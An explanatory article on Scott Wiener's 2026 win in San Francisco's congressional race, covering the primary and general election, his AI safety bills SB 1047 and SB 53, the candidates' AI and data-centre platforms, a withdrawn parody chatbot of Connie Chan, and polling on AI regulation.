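# Scott Wiener's 2026 campaign for Congress and AI as an issue in it

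## How did Scott Wiener win Nancy Pelosi's seat?

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, won election to the US House of Representatives in November 2026. He beat Connie Chan, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors (the city's legislature), in the final round. His district, California's 11th (CA-11), consists of nearly all of San Francisco. In January 2027 he takes over the seat from Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, who was first elected to Congress in 1987 and chose not to run again. Pelosi had endorsed Chan.

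Wiener, 56, will be the first openly gay person to represent San Francisco in Congress. He grew up in New Jersey and moved to the city after Harvard Law School. He worked as a deputy city attorney, sat on the Board of Supervisors from 2011 to 2016, and then joined the state Senate, where he became known for bills on housing construction and LGBTQ+ rights, according to KQED's *Scott Wiener Leads in San Francisco Congressional Race to Succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026). He also wrote two bills on the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which the bills define mainly by the computing power used to train them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, in September 2025.

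### An early start

Wiener announced his campaign on 22 October 2025, before Pelosi had said whether she would run again. She had said she would reveal her plans only after a statewide special election on 4 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California State Senator Eyes Pelosi's House Seat* (2025). If she had run again, he would have been challenging an incumbent from his own party. He spent most of his launch video promising to defend San Francisco against President Trump's agenda. He also cited his work on affordable housing and insurance, and his state law barring federal immigration agents from concealing their identities during operations.

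The turnout for a rival, Saikat Chakrabarti, seems to have hurried Wiener into the race. Chakrabarti had opened a campaign office in July 2025, and in October he held a launch event at the Chapel, a San Francisco venue. More than 1,000 people signed up, by his campaign's count, and about 600 came. The local news site Mission Local (2026) later wrote that the turnout "spooked" Wiener into entering before Pelosi had bowed out, an interpretation of his motives that is consistent with the timing.

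Chakrabarti had made more than $100 million as an early engineer at the payments company Stripe. He then worked on Bernie Sanders's 2016 presidential campaign, managed Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's first run for Congress in 2018 and became her chief of staff. He ran against the Democratic establishment as much as against Republicans, and called for Medicare for All, abolishing the immigration agency ICE and ending stock trading by members of Congress. He had never held elected office, but neither had Daniel Lurie, who had won the San Francisco mayor's race less than a year earlier as an outsider using his own wealth.

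Pelosi announced her retirement on 6 November 2025, giving San Francisco its first open House seat in nearly four decades. Chan joined the race two weeks later. She was born in Hong Kong and came to San Francisco at 13, where her family found a rent-controlled apartment in Chinatown, according to her official Board of Supervisors biography. She worked for Kamala Harris when Harris was the city's district attorney. In 2020 she won the board seat for the Richmond, a group of neighbourhoods in the city's north-west, and from 2023 she chaired the board's budget committee. Organised labour backed her for Congress.

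### The June primary

California puts all the candidates for a House seat on one primary ballot, and the top two advance to November regardless of party. Voters adopted this top-two primary in 2010. It means a strongly Democratic district like CA-11 can easily send two Democrats to the final round. With ordinary party primaries, the Democratic nominee would have faced a Republican with almost no chance of winning. The California Secretary of State's *U.S. House of Representatives District 11* (2026) page listed eight Democrats, two Republicans and one person with no party preference. Sending two Democrats to November was not unusual that year. Ballotpedia's *Two Democratic candidates running in the general election* (2026) counted nine same-party contests for Congress in California, eight of them between Democrats.

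Wiener led the polls throughout, so the contest in the spring was for second place. For a while Chakrabarti looked likely to take it. He hired more than 200 canvassers, advertised heavily on television and online, and spent at least $8.8 million in total. Polls showed him passing Chan, and one that his campaign released had him 15 points ahead of her. In *Connie Chan and Daniel Lurie Are the Biggest Winners*, an opinion piece sympathetic to Chan, Mitchell recalled that many people were dismissing her campaign only weeks before the vote.

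Then Chakrabarti's support fell. His leaflets and advertisements emphasized his work for Ocasio-Cortez, and his staff were certain that she would endorse him. On 16 April a reporter from Drop Site News asked her about the race, and she spoke for a minute without committing to anything. Four days later the outlet posted a second video, in which she declined to comment. Both videos spread widely. Wiener's campaign paid for a mass text message telling voters that Chakrabarti was lying about Ocasio-Cortez's support, and a political action committee supporting Chan sent out mailers on the same theme.

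Voters had already received another attack by mail in March, when a group called Abundant Future sent a mock holiday postcard with greetings from Chakrabarti in Maryland. He had declared a house there as his primary residence in 2018, which he called a paperwork mistake, saying he had bought the house for his parents. Abundant Future is a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Its mailer was an independent expenditure, meaning money that an outside group spends to support or oppose a candidate, separately from any candidate's campaign. Chakrabarti's canvassers told Mission Local that people at the door began repeating questions from the mailers, and that the campaign lost some voters who had pledged to support him.

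Chakrabarti called the missing endorsement "the clear turning point for us". barakgila (2026), a local political writer, thought it had mattered at least among insiders, but noted that most voters do not follow such a race closely. Mission Local gives several other causes. Young voters, whom Chakrabarti had courted, stayed at home. No union, city politician or major voter guide supported him. The local chapter of the Democratic Socialists of America shunned him because he had once given $10,000 to help Bilal Mahmood, a moderate who went on to unseat the city's only socialist supervisor. June voters leaned conservative by San Francisco standards and firmly rejected a proposal to raise taxes on large businesses.

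Pelosi, who had kept quiet about the race for months, endorsed Chan two weeks before the primary. "I know the Congress, and I know Connie," she said in a statement quoted in ABC30's *State Sen. Scott Wiener advances to general election* (2026). On the last weekend she attended a Chan event in a "CONNIE" T-shirt, according to the Washington Examiner's *California 11th district primary results* (2026), and Senator Adam Schiff endorsed Chan as well. Chan told Gazetteer SF that as late as April and May some voters had thought Pelosi was on the ballot, and that the endorsement had jolted people. Pelosi had predicted that Chan would do better than people expected, and Barmann (2026), in *Wiener and Chan Look Likely to Be Headed to November Ballot*, wrote the morning after the vote that she had been right. It is hard to say how much Pelosi contributed to Chan's rise, because the endorsement came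 within five weeks of the Ocasio-Cortez videos.

In the final count Wiener took 40.7% of the vote, Chan 29.7% and Chakrabarti 17.9%. Chakrabarti had about 15% in early reports, but later ballots favoured him. The San Francisco Department of Elections (2026) certified a citywide turnout of nearly 51%, or 271,520 voters.

### Two Democrats, five months

Wiener led the June primary, but Chan and Chakrabarti together had 47.6% of the vote, about seven points more than he did, so Chan could reach a majority if Chakrabarti's voters backed her. Chakrabarti's campaign had promised in April that he would support Chan if she beat him. He conceded the morning after the primary and tried to bring his voters over to her. According to a 9 June email obtained by Mission Local (2026), his field workers could keep canvassing until 10 July, now for Chan. Two days after the email, he turned his campaign committee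 into a new group, the SF Solidarity PAC, which could spend on other candidates. He had put $10 million of his own money into the campaign, and it was unclear how much remained.

Not all of Chakrabarti's voters were natural Chan voters, though. He had agreed with Chan about taxing business but with Wiener about making housing easier to build and allowing larger buildings on more land.

The two finalists differed most clearly on housing. Wiener argued for building much more and for accepting politically difficult compromises to do so. In the spring he had published a plan for eight million new homes, which Mission Local (2026) called ambitious. Chan put more weight on giving residents a say in what gets built and protecting them from the side effects of rapid change. She also said that zoning does not produce housing. 48 Hills (2026), a local outlet hostile to Wiener, took her side, noting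 that few developers were building in the city even after it had loosened its zoning and cut its fees. 48 Hills also attacked Wiener for opposing a proposed tax on billionaires and for spending an hour-long event without mentioning higher taxes on the rich. Chan called for progressive taxation at every level of government.

The leading candidates' positions on Israel were closer than the heat of the argument suggested. During the primary campaign, all three concluded that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza. The Jerusalem Post reported that the statement by Wiener, who is Jewish, upset Jewish constituents and led to the loss of his leadership role in the state legislature's Jewish caucus, though some local Jews still urged their community to vote for him. Wiener and Chan still disagreed about military aid to Israel. She opposed all funding for it for the time being, while he supported some.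 In the last days of the primary, there were reports that pro-Israel groups were secretly funnelling money to Chan. A person familiar with one of them, Democratic Majority for Israel, denied that its PAC was spending for her.

Establishment Democrats endorsed both candidates. Pelosi and Schiff backed Chan, as did Chakrabarti, an odd ally for them given how he had campaigned. Wiener had the support of the California Democratic Party, state attorney general Rob Bonta and Rafael Mandelman, the president of the board Chan sat on. Wiener ran on his record, which his campaign put at more than 100 state laws. Chan focused on the cost of living, promising to take on large corporations over prices and to lower the cost of health care, education and child care.

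### The November result

Chan conceded on Wednesday 4 November 2026, the day after the election, when a new batch of ballots left her 11 points behind Wiener. *Connie Chan concedes in congressional race to replace Pelosi* (Lopez, 2026) gave the count that evening as 97,876 votes to 78,594, or 55.5% to 44.5%, with an estimated 57% of ballots counted. On those numbers, Chan would have needed about 57% of the remaining votes to win. These figures are not final, and Chan expected the gap to narrow, but she said she could no longer see a path to victory.

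Zhou and Gilman (2026) argue in *Scott Wiener's experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole* that Chan never caught up with Wiener. He declared about a month before she did and had already spent a decade in the state Senate. Campaign filings showed at least $18 million in spending behind Wiener and $5 million behind Chan, and some of Wiener's support came from donors with an interest in AI policy. Money alone had not been enough in June, when Chakrabarti heavily outspent Chan and lost to her by 12 points. Wiener also had a long local record and a base of voters who already knew him.

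Higher turnout also helped Wiener. It rose to around 66% of the city's registered voters, roughly 80,000 more people than in June. Waldron (2026), in *Maps*, found that Wiener won by large margins in the parts of the city where many people voted. This shows where his majority came from, but not why those voters preferred him. Based on the June figures, he would have reached only about 52% even if every supporter of the minor candidates had moved to him. If his final share was close to the 55.5% of the early count, he must also have won over some Chakrabarti or Chan voters, or done especially well among people who had skipped the primary.

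The other contests on the ballot suggest that the result reflected more than the two candidates. Democrats did well nationally, but *A National Blue Wave, a Local Reckoning for Progressives* (Bultman, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more complicated outcome for the party's left wing in San Francisco. Chan, the left's candidate for Congress, was running in a city whose voters had rejected a business tax in June and elected a moderate mayor two years earlier.

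## What did Wiener's AI bills do, and had he watered them down?

On 20 April 2026, about six weeks before the primary, Chakrabarti accused Wiener of weakening his own AI safety law, SB 53, to suit the industry. Successive drafts of the bill confirm Chakrabarti's claim about fines and most of his claim about whistleblowers. He exaggerated when he called the law "practically meaningless", because it puts enforceable duties on the largest AI companies. But SB 53 was already weaker than the vetoed SB 1047.

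### SB 1047

Wiener began working on AI safety in 2023. According to Mission Local, he had met San Franciscans who feared that AI models might soon conduct cyberattacks, create biological weapons or escape human control. He introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. His press release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, described the bill as basic precautions for a handful of very large developers, with no new obligations for startups. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, supported the bill.

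The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices. It also covered modified versions of those models if the further training was large and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse and write a safety and security protocol explaining how the developer would test for dangerous abilities and when it would shut the model down. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and show the full version to the state attorney general on request. The developer would also have needed to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy it controlled,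 but not copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves.

Before releasing the model, the developer had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and take reasonable care to prevent that. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release it. The bill defined critical harm as any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
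- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same level of harm from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other harms of comparable gravity.

The attorney general would have enforced these duties in court. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model just above the $100 million threshold, the maximum first penalty would have been about $10 million. The attorney general could also have sought damages and court orders. Outside auditors would have checked each developer every year from 2026, and a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's regulations.

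Much of the technology industry fought the bill. Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, listed among its critics the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the startup incubator Y Combinator and the AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun. They objected that it regulated models instead of how people used them, so a developer might be liable for what a customer did with a model or for how someone else had modified it. They expected this to hurt startups and open-source projects most. Wiener answered that the attorney general could sue only if a developer had skipped its safety testing or precautions and a catastrophe followed. Under the final text, however, an imminent threat was enough for a penalty. The version Goldman described made developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, while the final one required only a signed statement.

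Pelosi opposed the bill in August 2024, calling it "well-intentioned but ill informed". OpenAI also opposed it that month, arguing that the federal government should regulate the safety of frontier models and that the bill could push companies out of California. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in June that such regulation was premature. After legislators adopted some of the changes Anthropic had asked for, he wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain.

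The Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August 2024, and the Senate approved the final version the next day. Newsom vetoed it a month later, arguing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and did not rest on enough evidence about where AI was heading. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and called for severe and enforceable consequences for bad actors.

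In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and had not raised these criticisms while there was still time to change it. He said the veto left powerful AI companies with no binding restrictions from US policymakers.

### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report on frontier models from a group of experts. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, was one of the group's three leaders. The final report, published on 17 June 2025, recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, report serious incidents and face outside evaluation, and that the state consider broader protection for whistleblowers.

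Wiener already had a new bill, SB 53, under way. It originally covered whistleblowers and CalCompute, SB 1047's proposed public computing cluster for researchers and startups. The Senate passed that version 37–0 in May. On 8 July, three weeks after the experts reported, Wiener added rules on safety plans and incident reports.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Newsom signed on 29 September, keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, secures its unreleased models and responds to incidents. The company, rather than the state, sets the standards in this document, but it must follow them. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version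 and its reasons within 30 days.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or escaping human control. When a large developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its assessment of these risks. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries about models it uses internally, normally every three months.

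| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Safety plan | Had to meet a standard of reasonable care | Developer chooses the measures, publishes them and must follow them |
| Shutdown | Developer had to be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
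| Release | Banned if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | No ban; summary of risk assessments required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Special whistleblower protection | Employees, and contractors and advisers working on critical risks | Only employees responsible for critical safety risks |
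| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30%, plus possible damages | $1 million per violation |
| CalCompute | Plan for a public cluster | Plan for a public cluster, if the state funds it |

The largest difference is that SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent disasters and held them liable if they failed, while SB 53 requires them to disclose their precautions and follow them. Wiener's office stressed in a September 2025 press release, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, that SB 53 created no new liability for harms caused by AI systems.

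### Chakrabarti's charge

Chakrabarti attacked Wiener over changes to SB 53 itself. New India Abroad reported that he said Wiener had met AI lobbyists and then cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. He also said that Wiener had reduced whistleblower protection until it was "out of line with every other industry", and that an AI super PAC was now backing Wiener as a reward.

He was right about the fine, although the $10 million maximum was in the bill for only about seven weeks. The text of 8 July provided for a civil penalty but left the amount blank. At a hearing on 16 July, Wiener agreed to three tiers of fines, with the highest for companies that knowingly put lives at risk. The legislature printed that version the next day. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists further amendments on 2 and 5 September, and by 5 September the maximum had fallen from $10 million to $1 million.

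Chakrabarti added that AI companies spend $1 million every 20 minutes. That is about $26 billion a year, which would fit only the biggest spenders. The $1 million maximum fine is small for the others too, at less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law allows the attorney general to fine. But the cap applies to each violation, so a company could face several fines at once.

The whistleblower clause also became narrower. The July version protected employees generally, along with outside firms that helped a developer assess catastrophic risks. The signed law protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so outside auditors and contractors who test models for dangerous behaviour lost their protection. The danger an employee reports must now be "specific and substantial", words the July version did not contain.

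California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report violations of the law, and SB 53 explicitly preserves that protection for AI company staff outside the safety teams. It is therefore misleading to say that this left AI workers worse off than workers in every other industry. The special clause adds to the general protection, and business groups complained that SB 53 gave one industry its own whistleblower rules. SB 53 does leave a narrower gap, because the new clause does not cover an engineer outside the safety team who sees a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. The experts' report had identified dangers of this kind as a reason to consider wider protection.

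The bill did change under industry pressure. In its second analysis of the bill, written for a hearing on 11 September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) said that the legislature had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns". The opponents were mostly business and technology associations. Three of them, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, thanked Wiener for changes made in the preceding weeks. The committee did not say who had asked for the lower fine, or whether Wiener had met lobbyists for particular AI companies about it. The three associations still called a $1 million fine excessive for a paperwork error, and they did not get the 60 days they wanted to correct violations before any penalty.

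Chakrabarti could have made a stronger case from the same amendments. The July version would have required annual independent audits from 2030. The September version dropped that requirement, and companies no longer had to publish their assessments of the risks from models they used internally. The list of incidents they must report also became much shorter. The July version would have required developers to report any theft of a model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. The signed law requires a report only if the theft leads to death, injury or a catastrophe.

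Some September changes made the bill stricter. The July version exempted every developer with less than $100 million in revenue. Under the signed law, any developer that passes the computing threshold must publish basic information about its models and report critical incidents, regardless of revenue, though the $1 million penalty applies only to large developers. The legislature also removed a 30-day grace period for minor violations and explicitly required large developers to comply with their own frameworks.

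That last duty is the main reason "practically meaningless" is too strong. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, said that it and other leading developers already followed most of the practices in the bill. If so, the law changed little on the day it took effect. But companies had been free to drop those practices, and Anthropic argued that competition might lead them to. Now a large developer that ignores its published safety plan, or misleads the public about it, can be taken to court. It is still hard to tell how much this matters in practice, because the state's first summaries of incident and whistleblower reports are not due until January 2027.

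### The case for the smaller bill

Wiener's supporters had made their case for SB 53 well before Chakrabarti's attack. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) quotes a letter from the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, that matched recommendations in the experts' report to sections of the bill, covering safety plans, risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblowers. Wiener's office made the same argument, and added that no other law required companies to disclose dangerous deception by their AI systems.

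The report explains the general design of SB 53, especially why it relies on disclosure, but not the September cuts. The experts had favoured independent evaluation, which the audits would have provided. They had also warned against using company size to decide whom to regulate, but the final bill raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

A second defence is that Wiener had to write something Newsom would sign. The veto made this a reasonable worry, and Wiener hinted at it in February 2026 when he predicted that audits could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Yet little in the veto message called for cuts such as the lower fine or the loss of the audits. Newsom had asked for severe consequences, and his main complaint was that SB 1047 applied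 only to the largest models, which is also largely true of SB 53. He may still have asked for a weaker bill in private.

Wiener presented SB 1047 and SB 53 to voters as one continuing effort. He told Mission Local in May 2026 that he had taken up AI safety early, lost once to industry opposition and then got a law passed. He said he wanted to extend California's AI safety rules nationwide. His platform for Congress went well beyond SB 53, with independent checks on developers, large fines and court orders to halt work on a model. SB 1047 had contained versions of all three.

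## What did the candidates propose to do about AI, and did voters care?

Wiener, Chakrabarti and Chan all wanted the federal government to regulate AI. Wiener proposed a stricter, national version of his California law. Chakrabarti would have required developers to get a federal licence before training a model, and he promised a federal job guarantee. Chan had the least detailed proposals. She doubted that AI would change as much as people claimed, and her priority was to stop it from taking jobs. Polls show that most Americans and most Californians were worried about AI in 2026, but there is much less evidence about San Francisco.

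### Three approaches to regulation

Chakrabarti announced his AI plan in April 2026, and Wiener released a technology platform in May, shortly before the primary. Chan had not released one by then, but in April she answered questions about technology from Mission Local, which Wiener declined to do. The table compares their positions as of May.

| | Wiener | Chakrabarti | Chan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | Third parties check that developers meet minimum standards | A federal agency tests models | No formal plan |
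| Power to stop a developer | Courts can halt work on a model | Developers need a licence to train a model | No formal plan |
| Public research | More federal funding, including for alignment | A publicly owned national AI laboratory | No formal plan |
| Job losses | Larger unemployment benefits, Medicare for All | Job guarantee, 32-hour week, Medicare for All | Regulate AI so that it does not take jobs |
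| Taxes | On AI companies and on industries that profit from using AI | On AI companies' profits and wealth, not their payrolls | No formal plan |
| Data centre moratorium | Against | For | For |

Scott Wiener's campaign (2026) proposed a federal body for AI safety and security under civilian control. The largest developers would have to publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents to federal authorities and be honest about the catastrophic risks of their models. SB 53 already requires much of this in California. Wiener also wanted to require them to publish complete model specifications, the documents that explain how a developer has trained a model to behave. Companies could redact genuine trade secrets.

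He also wanted third parties to verify that developers met minimum safety standards, such as testing their models for dangerous capabilities. Most AI companies say they run safety tests, but Mission Local noted that they have been reluctant to let outsiders verify the results. A developer that broke the rules would face large fines. If it was rich enough to pay them and carry on, a court could order it to stop developing the model. These penalties partly addressed Chakrabarti's complaint about the size of SB 53's fines.

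Chakrabarti wanted the government to step in earlier. His proposed Federal AI Safety Administration would test models itself, and developers would need a licence from it before training a model. To get the licence, a developer would have to agree to follow federal safety standards. The agency would have to rely on that promise because there would be no model to test yet. But it could refuse to let training begin, whereas under Wiener's plan a court would step in after a violation.

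Wiener and Chakrabarti also disagreed about how much of AI the public should own. Wiener wanted more federal money for research, including work on alignment, which tries to ensure that AI models share human values and follow instructions. This would build on SB 53's plan for CalCompute. Chakrabarti's campaign argued that better regulation was not enough and that the United States should build its own AI systems. It proposed a National AI Lab that would do safety research and develop tools for public services. The lab would be independent of the White House, like the Federal Reserve, so that no president could direct its research.

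Chan was sceptical of AI. She told Mission Local that it "might turn out to be a tech bubble" and questioned how sophisticated it was becoming. She still wanted regulation that prioritised safety and the workforce, but she had not said which agency would regulate AI or what companies would have to do.

### Jobs and taxes

Saikat Chakrabarti made jobs the centre of his plan. His campaign's press release, *The Engineer Who Helped Build the Tech Economy Is Now Running* (2026), cited a Layoffs.fyi count of nearly 96,000 technology workers who had lost their jobs so far that year. It also noted that Meta was cutting 8,000 jobs while planning to spend $115 billion on AI infrastructure. These figures don't show how many of the workers AI had replaced. Companies may also cut staff to help pay for data centres, or because they hired too many people earlier.

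He proposed a federal job guarantee, with work in fields such as infrastructure, clean energy and teaching, and a 32-hour week with no loss of pay. Wiener wanted a stronger safety net, and argued that Europeans were less anxious about AI than Americans because they knew they would keep their health care and child care if they lost their jobs. Both men supported Medicare for All. Chan wanted to prevent mass job losses. That goal is more ambitious than cushioning them, and it is hard to reconcile with her suspicion that AI was a bubble.

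Wiener's AI tax would have applied to AI companies and to other industries that used AI to increase their profits. To tax those other industries, the government would need to work out how much of a company's profit came from AI. Chakrabarti objected to taxing payrolls and wages because this makes human workers more expensive compared with machines. He wanted to tax AI companies' profits and wealth instead. Wiener's proposal is some evidence against the criticism from the left that he avoided talking about taxing the rich.

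### The data centre moratorium

The clearest disagreement was over a moratorium on new data centres, the large computing facilities used to train and run AI models. Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had called for one. Chan and Chakrabarti supported it at a debate in the spring, and Wiener did not. Chakrabarti saw it partly as a bargaining tool for getting AI companies to accept regulation.

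People object to data centres because they can be noisy, raise electricity prices and use a lot of power and water. Wiener and Chakrabarti agreed that AI companies should pay for the extra electricity capacity they need and that utilities should not pass the cost on to other customers. Chakrabarti would have required new data centres to run on clean energy and to recirculate their cooling water. Wiener preferred incentives for data centres to build their own green microgrids (small local power systems) and fees to help pay for the shift to clean energy. He also wanted data centres to use recycled water for cooling.

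Wiener's approach would let construction continue, but would make it cleaner only if the incentives and fees were large enough to change what companies build. A moratorium would stop the damage at once, but it would also slow the growth of American computing power while other countries kept building. In August, Mission Local asked Wiener and Chan whether they supported a moratorium and how they would keep American AI laboratories competitive internationally (Gilman, 2026, *Meet the S.F. congressional candidates*).

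### SB 53 as a national standard

Wiener said that California had "an outsized impact" when it regulated technology, but that ideally there would be federal standards for AI, data privacy and social media. After the first Trump administration repealed the federal net neutrality rule, which required internet providers to let all websites load at the same speed, Wiener wrote a California version. He now wanted to make that national too.

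Wiener supported a national standard without endorsing preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. In February 2026 he called President Trump's executive order against state AI laws "outrageous". His platform said that federal transparency rules "must build on California's SB 53". Such rules would extend California's protections to the whole country, whereas preemption without comparable federal rules would remove existing ones.

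In the autumn Wiener said that several other states had "copied and pasted" SB 53. California may go further. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but has since adopted many of its ideas, according to *Two progressives, one congressional seat* (Miller, 2026). In November Newsom published a long report in favour of tougher oversight of AI and said he was willing to call a special session of the legislature to pass new safeguards. If those safeguards pass, a federal law modelled on SB 53 alone could be weaker than California's rules by the time Congress votes on it.

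Wiener told Mission Local in May that he saw "a growing chorus" in Congress, especially among newer members, for making technology serve the public. He will now join a Democratic majority. Pho (2026), in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick*, wrote a week after the election that this majority appeared ready to regulate AI comprehensively at the national level for the first time. But Pho thought it unclear how much influence Wiener would have as a freshman. New members have no seniority and do not chair committees. Any bill would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and Trump had recently suggested that AI companies should regulate themselves.

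### Chan and Wiener in the autumn

Chan's position had moved closer to Wiener's by September, at least in emphasis. In the spring she had questioned whether AI was as advanced as its makers claimed. By 21 September, Mission Local was describing both finalists as wanting to rein in AI but disagreeing about how. At a televised debate on 1 October, both rejected Trump's suggestion that AI companies regulate themselves, then argued about which of them voters could trust to regulate AI.

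Wiener ran on his record. He called himself the "only candidate" who had regulated the industry, and said it was easy to criticize "when you've never lifted a finger for AI safety regulation". Chan responded by citing a 2024 San Francisco law that banned landlords from using AI to set rents. It was a weak example, because the law's author was Aaron Peskin, Chan's former boss on the Board of Supervisors, and Miller noted that by August 2026 the city had not enforced it against anyone. But it fit Chan's general approach of treating AI more as a question of rents and jobs than of catastrophes.

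Chan's stronger argument was about Wiener's supporters, some of whom had ties to the AI industry. At a second debate on 13 October, she asked him how people could "trust you to be able to regulate AI with integrity" (Zhou 2026, *Scott Wiener, Connie Chan spar over AI at debate*). Wiener's record was not a full answer, because the legislature had softened SB 53, the main achievement he cited, after the industry objected.

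### The Connie Chan chatbot

Wiener's campaign also used AI against Chan. In the first week of August it launched a parody chatbot that posed as her, with the slogan "Let's do nothing together", and advertised it on billboards. Barmann (2026), in *Scott Wiener Campaign Launches Connie Chan AI Chatbot*, described the chatbot as a fairly simple gimmick. Users could choose topics such as "Blocking Housing" or "Derailing Public Transit", and the bot gave cheerful confessions about Chan's votes, including one against a proposed bus lane on Geary Boulevard. When Barmann asked about homelessness, it returned to its prepared topics. A poll commissioned by Chan's campaign had just put her only five points behind Wiener.

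The local news site 48 Hills, in *Wiener's racist, sexist Anthropic AI chatbot attacks Chan* (2026), reported that the campaign had built the bot with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Barmann wrote only that it resembled chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. The 48 Hills article is openly hostile to Wiener, and its author, Tim Redmond, disclosed that his daughter worked for Chan's campaign. He also reported that in one answer the bot, speaking as Chan, described her accent as "so thick I can't understand myself". Chan's spokesperson, Ian Krager, called the bot's answers false, with "racist and sexist undertones", and said it showed that the AI industry had bought Wiener.

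Pelosi and other Democratic politicians criticized the chatbot too. On 7 August, Wiener announced that he was shutting it down and removing the billboards. He admitted that he had "clearly missed the mark" (Maxwell 2026: *Scott Wiener Removes Connie Chan Chatbot After Backlash From Pelosi, Other Democrats*). He said that he had never been afraid to take risks, and that the controversy had overtaken the issues he wanted to raise.

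All three candidates had supported requiring people to disclose AI-generated content and allowing lawsuits or prosecutions against those who use deepfakes to harm others. The chatbot was an obvious parody, which even Redmond called "patently fake", so it was not a deepfake in the usual sense. It was still awkward for a candidate who was asking voters to trust his judgement about AI, particularly because his own campaign had failed to catch the remark about Chan's accent.

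### What voters thought

National polls give the strongest evidence that AI mattered to voters in 2026. In an NBC poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Dan Walters's column *AI's Yin and Yang Role in California Politics* (Santa Monica Daily Press, 2026). This high figure combines two issues, and a voter can call many issues major factors without any one of them deciding the vote. Walters also reported that Democrats spent more than $100 million on ads accusing Republicans of being too accommodating to AI companies, and that voters approved dozens of local bans or moratoriums on data centres.

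In October, researchers at the University of Southern California surveyed 2,980 Americans and found that 76% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, and 78% thought the same about data centres (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*). Majorities of both parties agreed, although Democrats were more likely to say so about AI (86%) than Republicans (68%). Even among people who used AI every day, 73% wanted more regulation. The survey did not measure how much people cared about regulation compared with other issues, such as the cost of housing.

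Other polls suggest that the public mainly wanted AI to slow down. In an AP-NORC poll, 64% agreed that AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. They were worried about jobs but optimistic about what AI could do for science.

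Statewide polls found similar views in California, especially on data centres. In July, the Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC, 2026) reported that 73% of adults and 77% of likely voters opposed building an AI data centre in their area. Opposition was strongest in Los Angeles and the Inland Empire to its east, but reached at least two in three people in every major region. In a February Emerson College poll, reported by the Dallas Express, 47% of likely voters opposed a data centre in or near their community and 24% favoured one. Opposition may have grown in the five months between the polls, but part of the difference probably comes from the questions, since more than a quarter of Emerson's respondents took neither side. The Emerson poll also found that 63% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry, while about 8% expected it to add jobs.

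None of these polls is a good measure of opinion in San Francisco. About 2% of Californians live there, so the PPIC sample of 1,578 adults would have included about 30 San Franciscans. The city is also unusual because many residents work for AI companies or depend on the money those companies bring in. They might know more about the risks than other Californians, or have more to lose from regulation.

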